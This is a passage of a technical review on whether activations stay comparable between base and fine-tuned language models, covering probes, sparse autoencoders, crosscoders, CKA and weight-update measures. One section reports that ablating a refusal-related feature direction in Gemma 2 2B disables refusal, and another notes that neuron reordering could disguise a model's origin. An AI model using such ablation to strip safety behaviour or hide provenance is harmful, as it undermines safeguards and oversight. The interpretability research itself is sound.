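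The simplest check is to compare the base model's vector at one token with the tuned model's vector at another. If these mismatched pairs also have a cosine similarity of 0.95, a similarity of 0.96 for matched pairs is almost no evidence that fine-tuning preserved the activations. Researchers can also subtract a mean vector before taking the cosine. Subtracting the base model's mean from both vectors keeps any constant offset that fine-tuning added, while subtracting each model's own mean removes it. Comparing the two results shows how much of the drift is the same for every token.

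A more direct measure is the average squared drift divided by the variance of the base activations across tokens. In the example above, this ratio would be 2 if the token-specific parts were unrelated and 0 if they were identical. If a few directions vary enormously from token to token, they will dominate this ratio too, unless each direction is first scaled by its own variance. Chopra reports none of these baselines, so we can't tell from the raw cosines how much token-specific content survived.

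As a check, Chopra passed both models' activations through Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google trained on the Gemma 3 models. The largest autoencoder has a dictionary of 262,144 directions, called features. An activation's code lists the strength of each feature, and most of these strengths are zero. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the base and tuned codes fell to 0.557 for MultiNLI, about 0.71 for mathematics and refusals, and 0.873 for tool calling. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for MultiNLI.) Chopra concludes that the activations' apparent stability masks significant semantic drift.

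Part of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 may be a useful correction, because the autoencoder subtracts a learned offset that can remove much of the shared mean. But the dictionary can also exaggerate a change. It sets every feature strength below a threshold to zero, so a tiny movement of the activation can make a feature disappear. A very large dictionary may also contain near-duplicate features. If a small drift replaces one feature with another whose direction has a cosine of 0.95 with it, the reconstructed activations are nearly the same, but the codes have a cosine of 0. Adding random noise of the same size as the drift to the base activations would show how far the codes move without any learning, but Chopra doesn't report this test. The result still matters to anyone who interprets a model by its active features, because the list would look quite different after tuning.

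The drift in the early layers lay mostly along one direction. After subtracting the average drift, Chopra found that a single direction explained 68–89% of the remaining variation at layer 7, depending on the task, compared with 17–33% at layer 22. A few tokens with unusually large activations could produce such a direction by themselves. Whatever the cause, a probe perpendicular to that direction would pick up little of the early drift.

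Chopra's refusal run yielded 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, and Chopra also argues from this that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly. But the method selects ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so the counts reflect only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The raw cosines are evidence against the claim, because they show that refusal training moved layer 7 less than training on mathematics or MultiNLI did.

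Full chat tuning moves some tokens' activations much further. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six base models with their chat versions: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). They ran both models in each pair on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text. At about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network, a median across models of 13.0%, 17.1% and 12.7% of tokens had a cosine below 0.9. At those tokens, the drift was at least 44% of the base vector's length. Unlike in Chopra's models, drift did not grow steadily with depth. Galichin and colleagues don't subtract the mean either, so the other tokens may have changed more than their cosines suggest.

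### Whether sparse autoencoders transfer

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model transfer to its chat version better than these differences might suggest. Researchers reported this in July 2024 for the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They replaced the chat model's activations with the base autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the remaining layers predicted text. In Mistral, the loss was almost the same as with an autoencoder trained on the chat model, although the base autoencoder used more features per token. These results exclude tokens whose activations had extremely large norms, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The researchers found no such transfer in Gemma v1 2B.

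The usual way of reporting this loss makes transfer look better than it is. Mistral's normal loss was 1.70, and erasing the layer's activations raised it to 10.37. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 2.0 would count as recovering 97% of the difference, even though a rise of 0.3 is serious damage to a language model.

To compare activations directly, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on pretraining text, for each of the six base models at all three depths, and measured the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Switching from pretraining text to chat conversations, still in the base model, increased this unexplained variance by about 5%, roughly twice the further 2–3% added by switching to the chat model. Autoencoders trained on the chat models and chat data did about 9% better than those transferred from the base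 models, with a quarter as much training data.

In the Qwen2.5 models, transfer caused almost no degradation. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would have made the base models more like chat models.

This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning preserves the coordinates of the residual stream. Autoencoders from one of McCann's separately trained models failed on most layers of another, whereas here changing the model worsened the result by only 2–3%. Still, the directions with the most variance dominate this measure, so a low-variance direction could change meaning without affecting the result much.

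### Old features in new contexts

The 2024 researchers took successful transfer as a sign that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the autoencoders also work at tokens where the activations differ a lot. They propose feature drift, in which the base model's dictionary stays relevant but fine-tuning changes when and how strongly each feature is active.

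To test this, they took only the tokens with a cosine below 0.9 and passed both models' activations through the base autoencoder. The squared error of the chat model's reconstruction was 30–70% of the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. They also divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one, and found ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. Since the autoencoder activates 100 features per token, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

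Both results fit feature drift, but each is a weak test of it. Selecting tokens with a large distance between the models makes it easy for the reconstruction error to be smaller than that distance. It also guarantees some turnover among the active features, and near-ties for the last places in the top 100 would add more. Comparing this turnover with the turnover from random changes of the same size would show how much is specific to fine-tuning.

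Their case study of refusal is more informative. They computed the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, at the last position before the model's answer. They then found the base autoencoder's features that responded most to harmful requests in each model, and combined those features' directions to approximate the refusal direction.

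| Direction used | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 features selected in the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| 64 features selected in the base model | 0.34 | about 70% | below 5% |

Removing the combination of 64 features selected in the chat model disabled refusal as effectively as removing the refusal direction itself. Only 5 of those features were also selected in the base model. Chat tuning therefore made a mostly different set of existing features respond to harmful requests, and those features help cause refusal.

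A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from many weaker features or from something the base dictionary lacks. Galichin and colleagues tested the features' effects only in the chat model, so the experiment doesn't show that the same directions would cause refusal in the base model.

Whether a drifted feature has kept its meaning depends on how researchers defined that meaning. They often name a feature after the texts that activate it, and this label can become wrong if the feature starts responding to different texts. A label based on how the feature changes the model's behavior may remain correct, because later layers can still respond to the direction as before. A probe for harmful requests fitted on the base model could therefore miss the refusal features in the fine-tuned model, even if steering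 along them worked in both models.

### Directions that seem to exist in only one model

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Each feature has one strength per token but two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activation and one for the tuned model's. A feature whose base direction has almost zero length seems to be new in the tuned model. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web pages and chat conversations. The standard method found 3,176 chat-only features.

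Most of them turned out to be artefacts. The standard method limits the number of active features with a penalty proportional to

strength × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

If the base model represents a concept only weakly, the penalty can shrink the concept's base direction to zero. The penalty is also the same whether a concept has one shared feature or a separate feature for each model, so training can split a shared concept into one feature that seems base-only and another that seems chat-only.

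To check each chat-only feature, Minder and colleagues found the multiples of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations and the chat model's. The ratio of the first multiple to the second should be near 0 for a direction that only the chat model uses and near 1 for one that both use equally. They counted a feature as an artefact if the ratio exceeded 0.6. They then repeated the analysis with BatchTopK, a training method that limits the average number of active features and has no penalty on length. A concept split into two features counts twice towards that limit, which discourages splitting.

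| Base model and further training | Tuned-only features, standard method | Artefacts | Tuned-only features, BatchTopK | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat tuning | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat tuning | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat tuning | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, extended RL | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

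With the better method, less than 0.2% of the Gemma crosscoder's features appear only after chat tuning, and no new ones appear after medical training or RL. The chat-only features have recognisable subjects, such as false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing.

These results are compatible with feature drift. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new direction from an old one that has become active in new contexts. Their standard crosscoder contains examples of the latter. It has 109 pairs of a base-only feature and a chat-only feature whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and in about 60% of these pairs the two features are active mainly on different texts.

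### How a crosscoder could hide a change of coordinates

A crosscoder can find many shared features even if the two models represent them in different directions. If fine-tuning had rotated the entire residual stream, the crosscoder could learn a vector for each concept in its original direction for the base model and another in the rotated direction for the chat model. The two vectors would have the same length, so every feature would count as shared, and the reconstructions would be equally good. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's would reveal a large rotation as a large difference, and an autoencoder trained only on the base model would fail to reconstruct the chat model's activations.

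The crosscoder's only direct evidence of a rotation is the cosine between each feature's two directions. In the standard Gemma crosscoder, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9. In the BatchTopK version, only 61% did, so the other 39% had directions at least 26 degrees apart. Some of these features may have been active too rarely for a precise fit, and others may reflect real changes in direction. The high cosines also need caution, because Minder and colleagues started crosscoder training with the same values for both models' directions, so features that this training hardly changed would look aligned in any case.

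Minder and colleagues' swapping experiments are a stronger test because they use the chat model's own layers. In one, the researchers replaced the chat model's activations at layer 13 with the base model's, except at the template tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The chat model's remaining layers therefore processed base-model vectors at almost every position. The KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones was 0.24 over full responses and 0.51 over nine tokens near the start of the response.

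The chat model's predictions changed, but they would have changed far more if its later layers had received vectors in unrelated coordinates. This model's later layers can evidently use the base model's layer-13 activations almost as they are. Much of the chat-specific information lies in a small number of template tokens, which carried enough of it to keep the predictions fairly close. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are active mainly on those tokens. Comparisons on plain web text, which has no template tokens, can therefore miss an important part of what chat tuning changed.

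### SFT compared with RL

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with RL on the same dataset, updating all the weights, and used crosscoders to compare the two methods. After either method, most features had directions of similar length in the base and tuned models, and features specific to one model were rare. SFT introduced many specialised features early in training, which then stabilised, while RL made smaller changes throughout.

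The models' scores also suggest that RL preserved more than SFT did. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It scored 76.1 after RL and 30.1 after SFT, although both methods improved its mathematics.

The difference in specialised features between SFT and RL is less certain, because the crosscoders used the same kind of length penalty that produced the artefacts in Gemma. In the RL-trained Qwen model that Minder and colleagues examined, 58 of the 59 apparently new features were artefacts. If SFT strengthens existing features more than RL does, the penalty would shrink more of those features' base-model directions to zero and make the features look specific to SFT. A larger weight update could also explain the larger changes under SFT, as it could for the singular directions. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare checkpoints whose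 weights had moved equally far would separate these explanations.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that were more active after RL on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. Disabling a small set of them reduced the RL model's performance across tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model's. This suggests that the base model already had usable versions of those features. A crosscoder stores a separate direction for each model, so it doesn't by itself show that a feature has the same direction in both.

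### Reading the subject of narrow fine-tuning

If directions keep their meaning, the drift should be interpretable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. The base model was usually the chat model from which the narrow training started. The researchers ran each model and its base on 10,000 unrelated pretraining texts and averaged the drift in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.

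Inserting this average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word produced a list of likely words. At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, one of the top words was "Culinary". Adding the average to the tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data, even in response to unrelated requests.

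The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the training was about. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent with only ordinary access to the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

This method works only if the two models share directions. If the tuned model's activations were the base model's multiplied by a rotation R, the average drift would be

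(R − I) × (average base activation)

where I is the identity matrix. That vector would depend on the rotation and would have no reason to resemble the training subject. The readable results are therefore evidence that the directions involved kept their meaning. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the residual stream, because averaging over thousands of texts removes any drift that varies in sign from one token to the next.

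The traces seem to arise because every training example has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the tuned activation's component along the average drift with the base model's. The tuned models then predicted their training data worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better.

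Mixing in other data weakened the traces. Adding one pretraining text for every ten training documents already made a clear difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the extra data also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well.

Chat tuning left little or no readable trace of this kind. Its data covers many subjects, so no single constant direction would help on all of it. Galichin and colleagues still found large drift in chat models on ordinary text, so the lack of a trace doesn't mean that chat tuning moves activations less. More of the drift probably depends on the context than in narrow fine-tuning, and so cancels in the average. Narrow fine-tuning is therefore a poor model of chat tuning for studying drift, because it makes the change unusually constant and easy to read.

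Even narrow training can disturb more than one direction. Gemma 3 1B was the exception in the replacement test, as its predictions on web text got slightly worse. Replacing components along unrelated directions also did noticeable damage in this model, which the researchers attribute to the tuned model's representations having diverged substantially from the base model's.

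## Training regimes that break the comparison

There is good reason to distrust a comparison of activations when the chat tuning was unusually heavy, when the further training was on the scale of pretraining, or when the wrong model was chosen as the base. Researchers have measured the failure in activations only for heavy chat tuning. In the other two cases, the evidence comes from the weights or from running parts of one model inside the other.

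### Gemma v1 2B

Researchers showed in 2024 that base-model autoencoders transfer to chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but they found no such transfer in Google's first-generation Gemma 2B. They attributed this to its weights, which differ far more between the base and chat versions than in other pairs. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* supports this explanation, reporting that post-training changed the first Gemma generation roughly ten times as much as the second. The weights of Gemma 2 2B, a second-generation model, moved by 4.9% on average, so the first-generation update was probably about half the size of the weights.

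A second group repeated the test with autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on base models. They tested a Gemma model that had been chat-tuned and then trained further on Python code, and a Mistral-7B model trained further on mathematics. They ran each autoencoder on about 256,000 tokens of the kind of text it had been trained on.

| | Gemma v1 2B, base | Gemma v1 2B, chat and Python | Mistral-7B, mathematics |
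|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Variance explained | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Features active per token | 54 | 85 | 90 |
| Features that never activate | 48.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation. The score of −10.27 means the squared error was about eleven times the variance. The average cosine between the base and tuned Gemma activations was 0.66, or a drift of about 82% of their length if the lengths are equal. In Mistral, most of the cosines were close to 1.

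In this Gemma model, the drift clearly isn't small and the tools clearly don't transfer, but the directions may have survived. Suppose fine-tuning had added the same vector to every activation, with a squared length ten times the variance. An autoencoder that couldn't express this offset would score about −9, even if everything specific to each token had stayed the same. An offset could also explain why nearly all the silent features became active, since it can push many of them just past their activation thresholds, and the ones the group checked were only weakly active. Subtracting each model's mean activation first would separate an offset from a change of direction, but neither group reports doing so.

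A constant offset probably doesn't explain the whole change. It would leave a feature's strengths in the base and fine-tuned models highly correlated across tokens, as long as the feature stayed above its threshold. For Gemma features that were active in the base model, this correlation averaged 0.39, compared with 0.96 in Mistral. The drop varied between features, and about a tenth of the Gemma features still had a correlation above 0.8.

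The second group also calculated how strongly each feature's direction raises or lowers the score of every vocabulary token, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two Gemma models. They took this as a sign that the features kept their downstream effects. But the calculation multiplies the same direction by each model's unembedding, so it mainly compares the unembeddings. Still, two models with unrelated coordinates would show no such agreement, so the tuned Gemma model seems to have kept the base model's coordinates, at least at the output end.

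### Specialist models

Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from the general Qwen2.5 base models and continued pretraining on large amounts of code or mathematics. Altaf measured updates 89% and 92% as large as the weights in the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Coder models, and 156% as large in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their weights had cosine similarities of between 0.20 and 0.60 with those of the general models.

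*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found somewhat higher cosines, from 0.52 to 0.75, in four specialist models. Its average weights every tensor in a block equally, including the small normalisation tensors, which probably changed less. It reports a relative distance of 83% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 30–47% for the other three. The lower figures are hard to reconcile with such low cosines unless the calculation divided by the sum of the two models' norms. If it did, doubling them to correct for this gives about 61–94%, which is consistent with the other measurements.

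The 156% update also shows that the mathematics model's weights grew. If t is the norm of the tuned weights divided by that of the base weights, and c is their cosine, then

r² = t² − 2ct + 1

With r at 1.56 and c between 0.20 and 0.60, t must be between about 1.4 and 1.9. This fits the smaller singular values that He and Cao found in the general model. One of the two models is the ancestor of the other, although He and Cao treated them as different pretrained models.

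Even a cosine of 0.20 is far above the roughly 0.00003 expected by chance for two unrelated sets of a billion weights. The specialists therefore kept some of the weight structure they started with, but their residual streams may not have kept the same directions.

Neither study measured activations in these pairs. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure* came closest to a direct test. It gradually replaced one layer of a tuned model with the base model's corresponding layer and measured the loss on Wikipedia text along the way. In four pairs with ordinary post-training, no single replacement raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model, replacing the first layer raised it by up to 9.09 nats, and replacing any one of 27 of the 28 layers raised it by more than 0.1. In the mathematics model, replacing the first layer raised it by up to 6.52 nats. For comparison,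 guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a total loss of about 12 nats.

Base layers therefore no longer work inside the specialists. This is strong evidence that the interface between layers changed, but it doesn't show how. A base layer's output could point in the right directions but be too weak for a model whose weights had grown by half. The first layer could also have taken over work that later layers now rely on. Recording both models' activations on the same text would distinguish these cases from a change in what the directions mean.

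### What heavily trained Llama models suggest

Some activation measurements exist for other models with a great deal of further training, and they are more encouraging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, wanted to detect whether one language model descends from another. They compared Llama-2-7B with a range of derivatives, including Code Llama, and with unrelated models. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two models place the same texts in a similar arrangement relative to one another. If each row of X and Y holds one model's activation for a text, after subtraction of the mean, then linear CKA is

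CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norms are Frobenius norms. The average was 0.96 for the derivatives and 0.24 for the unrelated models.

A high CKA score cannot establish that two models share coordinates, because rotating one model's activations leaves CKA unchanged. If the first model's activations are X and the second's are Y = XR, where R is a rotation, CKA is exactly 1, even though every probe trained on the first model could fail on the second. The average also includes a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B, which would naturally score high because it had no further training.

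A second experiment is more useful here because its result does depend on the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B's layer-18 activations to tell true answers from false ones. Its accuracy was about 80% on fine-tuned versions of the model, such as Chinese-Llama-2-7B, and about 50%, close to chance, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. A tool built on the base model's activations can evidently still work after substantial retraining. However, a true-or-false classifier needs only a few directions to be preserved, so the rest of the residual stream could have changed a lot.

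Later work also found a much smaller gap in CKA between related and unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven model families on 200 questions. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, and the two ranges overlapped. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version had a CKA of only 0.816, although post-training had moved the weights by about 1.5%. A CKA of 0.82 could therefore come from an ordinary related pair or from two unrelated models. Different ways of scaling the activations may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

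### The wrong base

A comparison can also fail because the base model isn't the tuned model's parent. The main released OLMo 2 1B base model, for example, isn't the parent of the released SFT checkpoint. Altaf found a cosine of 0.00 between their weights across all 112 attention and feed-forward matrices, so the two models did not start from the same random weights. The model card has no explanation for the mismatch, and Altaf hasn't confirmed its cause with the developers.

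Rank measures do not reveal this mistake, because the difference between the SFT model and the wrong base has about the same rank as a normal fine-tuning update. Its stable rank, as a fraction of the maximum, is 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the true update and far below the 0.336 of noise.

This happens because the difference between two trained matrices inherits the strong directions of both. Suppose two unrelated matrices each have a Frobenius norm F and a largest singular value σ. Their difference has a squared norm of about 2F². Their strongest directions barely overlap, so the largest singular value of the difference stays close to σ. The stable rank is then about

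2F² / σ²

or twice that of either matrix alone. Trained matrices have low stable ranks compared with noise, so the difference between them does too. Stable rank also ignores overall size, so it can't register that this supposed update is about 140% of the weights.

The relative size of the weight change would have flagged the wrong base for OLMo, but it can't always distinguish a heavily fine-tuned model from an unrelated one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's weights moved by 156%, more than the 141% expected between two unrelated models of equal norm. The cosine between the weights separates the two cases clearly, at 0.20 or more for the specialists and 0.00 for the wrong base.

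Cosine similarity identifies the base model less clearly when the candidates are closely related. OLMo's developers ran the last part of pretraining three times. The weights from each of the two runs that did not lead to the SFT model have a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model's weights, compared with 0.995 for its true parent. Assuming the update is orthogonal to the base weights, using one of those two runs as the base would give an update of about 13–14% instead of 9.8%.

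No one has published a test comparing activations in the mismatched OLMo pair. Separately initialised models don't share coordinates, so we should expect the activations not to be comparable in any of the three senses.

### Regimes without a direct test

Long reasoning distillation is the most doubtful of the remaining cases. The enlarged attention output matrices that He and Cao measured could make a probe's threshold inaccurate even if the directions stayed intact. None of these studies ran the parent model's probes or autoencoders on the distilled model, which would be necessary to test this.

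DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Zhu and colleagues list its base only as "Qwen-1.5B", which could also mean the general model. They probably used the mathematics model, because they found 2.8% of the weights unchanged, whereas Altaf found only 0.1% unchanged between the mathematics model and the general one. Using the general model would have added all the changes from the mathematical specialisation to the measured update.

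Prolonged RL seems less likely to break the comparison. Training for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would move a weight of 0.02 by about 0.3%, by the random-walk estimate. Zhu and colleagues saw little rotation of the leading directions after a run of that length, and Minder and colleagues found no new features after extended RL. Neither result shows that tools transfer, which still has to be tested directly.

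A high learning rate could bring the weight changes in an ordinary run into the range where Gemma v1 failed. Moving a weight of 0.02 by half its value takes about 250,000 random-walk steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but only 2,500 at 2 × 10⁻⁴. It is unknown whether activations remain comparable at such high rates.

Tests of transfer also leave a wide gap between small and large weight changes. Base autoencoders work well on the chat version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose weights moved by about 11%, but fail on Gemma v1, where the change was perhaps 50%. The mid-training of Granite-3.3 8B, at 17.5%, falls in between. The size of the change may not be what determines whether the autoencoders transfer, since the data and the kind of training also differ.

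Changing the vocabulary can also misalign token positions. If the tuned model splits a word into two tokens where the base model has one, later positions no longer refer to the same text in both models. Researchers can compare activations at the ends of words, where both models have processed the same characters, but the number of preceding tokens still differs. Adding a few special tokens causes less disruption because ordinary text still splits the same way. The vocabularies in the Gemma and Mistral test differed by only one padding token, so its results don't cover a new tokeniser.

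A tool built on the base model's activations can't be applied directly to a model whose residual stream has a different width. Sheared-Llama-1.3B and 2.7B, which were pruned from Llama-2-7B, have streams of 2,048 and 2,560 dimensions, while the original has 4,096. CKA can compare streams of different widths, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues chose it, but a probe would need a fitted map between the two streams.

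### Failures at particular tokens and layers

A base model and its fine-tuned version can have activations that are comparable on average but not at a few token positions. The 2024 autoencoder study excluded tokens whose activation vectors had extremely large norms, because autoencoders trained on one model could not reconstruct these vectors in the other. Most of these tokens were beginning-of-text markers, newlines, or other tokens near the start of the text.

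Chat tuning also changed which tokens had such vectors. In the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, all of these tokens were opening markers. In the chat version, these tokens were more than three times as common, and 71% were other tokens in the first ten positions. In Mistral-7B, newlines made up 26% of these tokens in the base model and 46% in the chat model.

Cosine similarity can miss this kind of failure. Suppose ordinary vectors in the stream have a length of 45 and the first token's vector has a length of 300. If fine-tuning rotates the long vector until its cosine with the original is 0.999, the vector moves by about 13, or 30% of the length of an ordinary vector. A change in length alone would leave the cosine at exactly 1. Later tokens often attend strongly to the first position, so replacing its activation with a poor reconstruction also disturbs the activations at later positions.

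The failure can be repaired with little additional training. The researchers continued training the Mistral base autoencoder on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. It then performed about as well as a chat autoencoder trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with the extreme vectors included. The base dictionary evidently needed only a modest adjustment.

Comparing activations is also less reliable at chat-template tokens. The base model may have seen few or none of these tokens in pretraining, so its activation there can reflect an unfamiliar symbol, while the chat model has learned to gather information about the request at the same position. Minder and colleagues found that the difference between the models' predictions was more than three times as large over nine tokens near the start of the answer as over the whole answer, so an average over long responses would hide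 most of the early difference.

Some failures are specific to the first or last layers. Llama-3.2-1B had one of the largest post-training updates in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure*, at 15.6% (above the 13% limit given in the paper's abstract). Replacing the tuned model's first layer with the base model's raised the loss by about 0.15 nats, and replacing its last layer raised it by 2.76 nats. For nearly all the layers in between, the swap had almost no effect on the loss.

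Replacing all 16 layers raised the loss by 2.68 nats, about the same as replacing the last one alone. The tuned model's embeddings, final normalisation and output head stayed in place. The mismatch is therefore probably mainly between the last layer and the output, where no later layer can correct an error. A probe on the middle layers could still work in this model, but one on the last layer should be tested separately. Chopra also found the largest drift in the deepest of the three layers he measured.

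### How to check a pair of models

The cheapest check is the weight cosine between the tuned model and every plausible parent, matrix by matrix. Known cases give some idea of what to expect:

| Pair | Weight cosine |
|---|---|
| Base models and their ordinary post-trained versions | 0.99 or higher |
| General Qwen2.5 models and their specialists | 0.20–0.75 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT and the wrong base | 0.00 |
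| One Qwen2.5-1.5B feed-forward layer, before and after reordering its neurons | 0.002 |

The last row shows that a low cosine doesn't prove two models are unrelated. Randomly reordering the neurons inside that layer changed neither its output nor the residual stream, but it removed nearly all the similarity between the layer's weights and those of the instruction-tuned version. Ordinary training doesn't reorder neurons like this, but someone who wanted to disguise a model's origin could. The reordering would leave the embeddings and normalisation weights unchanged, so those are worth comparing separately before concluding that two models are unrelated.

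To measure the size of the update, researchers should subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in float32. The number of exactly equal weights shows how much of the update rounding may have hidden. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored the weights only in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed, and he discarded those runs. After he switched to float32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by storing the weights in float32. With released checkpoints, they can only estimate the rounding error and avoid drawing conclusions from the parts of the update that it could have produced.

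A random matrix of the same shape as the update gives a baseline for the rank measures. Adding random noise of the same size as the update to the base model shows how much disturbance the size alone would cause. Altaf used this noise test to measure accuracy, but it would work equally well for activations. If the real update causes much less drift than the noise, it mostly lies in directions that disturb the network little. If it causes more, its relative size was a poor guide to the drift. Training the base model for the same number of steps on unrelated text would also help, by separating the effects of the new data from those of training in general.

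After these weight measurements, activation drift should be measured by running both models on identical token sequences. The results should be kept separate for each layer and for the first position, template tokens, newlines and ordinary text. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares differently pretrained models, but its measures are convenient here. At every layer, starting with the embedding output, it calculates the average distance and average cosine between the two models' vectors at the same position, as well as their CKA. Each number needs a baseline, such as pairs of vectors from different tokens, or the same measurement on an unrelated model of the same width.

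The cosine and CKA are most useful together, after subtracting each model's mean activation. If both are well above their baselines, the models probably share coordinates. A high CKA with a cosine near its baseline suggests that the activations kept their arrangement but rotated within the residual stream, so a fitted rotation might realign the two models' activations. If both are low, the arrangement has changed, and a rotation won't be enough.

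None of these studies supports a universal cut-off for any of the measures. The CKA of 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version would look worryingly low next to Zhang and colleagues' averages, even though the two models' weights are nearly the same. A weight cosine of 0.99 can still correspond to a 14% update, and Altaf's random update of 12.7% was enough to wreck a model.

The last step is to run the intended tool on the tuned model, since a researcher who needs one probe doesn't need the whole stream to match. The researcher can compare the tool's score with its score on the base model for the same text, and with the score of a tool trained on the tuned model. If the tool does badly, the simplest repair that works suggests the cause. If adjusting a threshold or subtracting a new mean is enough, the activations have probably shifted along directions that kept their meaning.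 If the tool needs a rotation, the coordinates have moved. If it works only after retraining on the tuned model's activations, the information is still there, but the model represents it differently.
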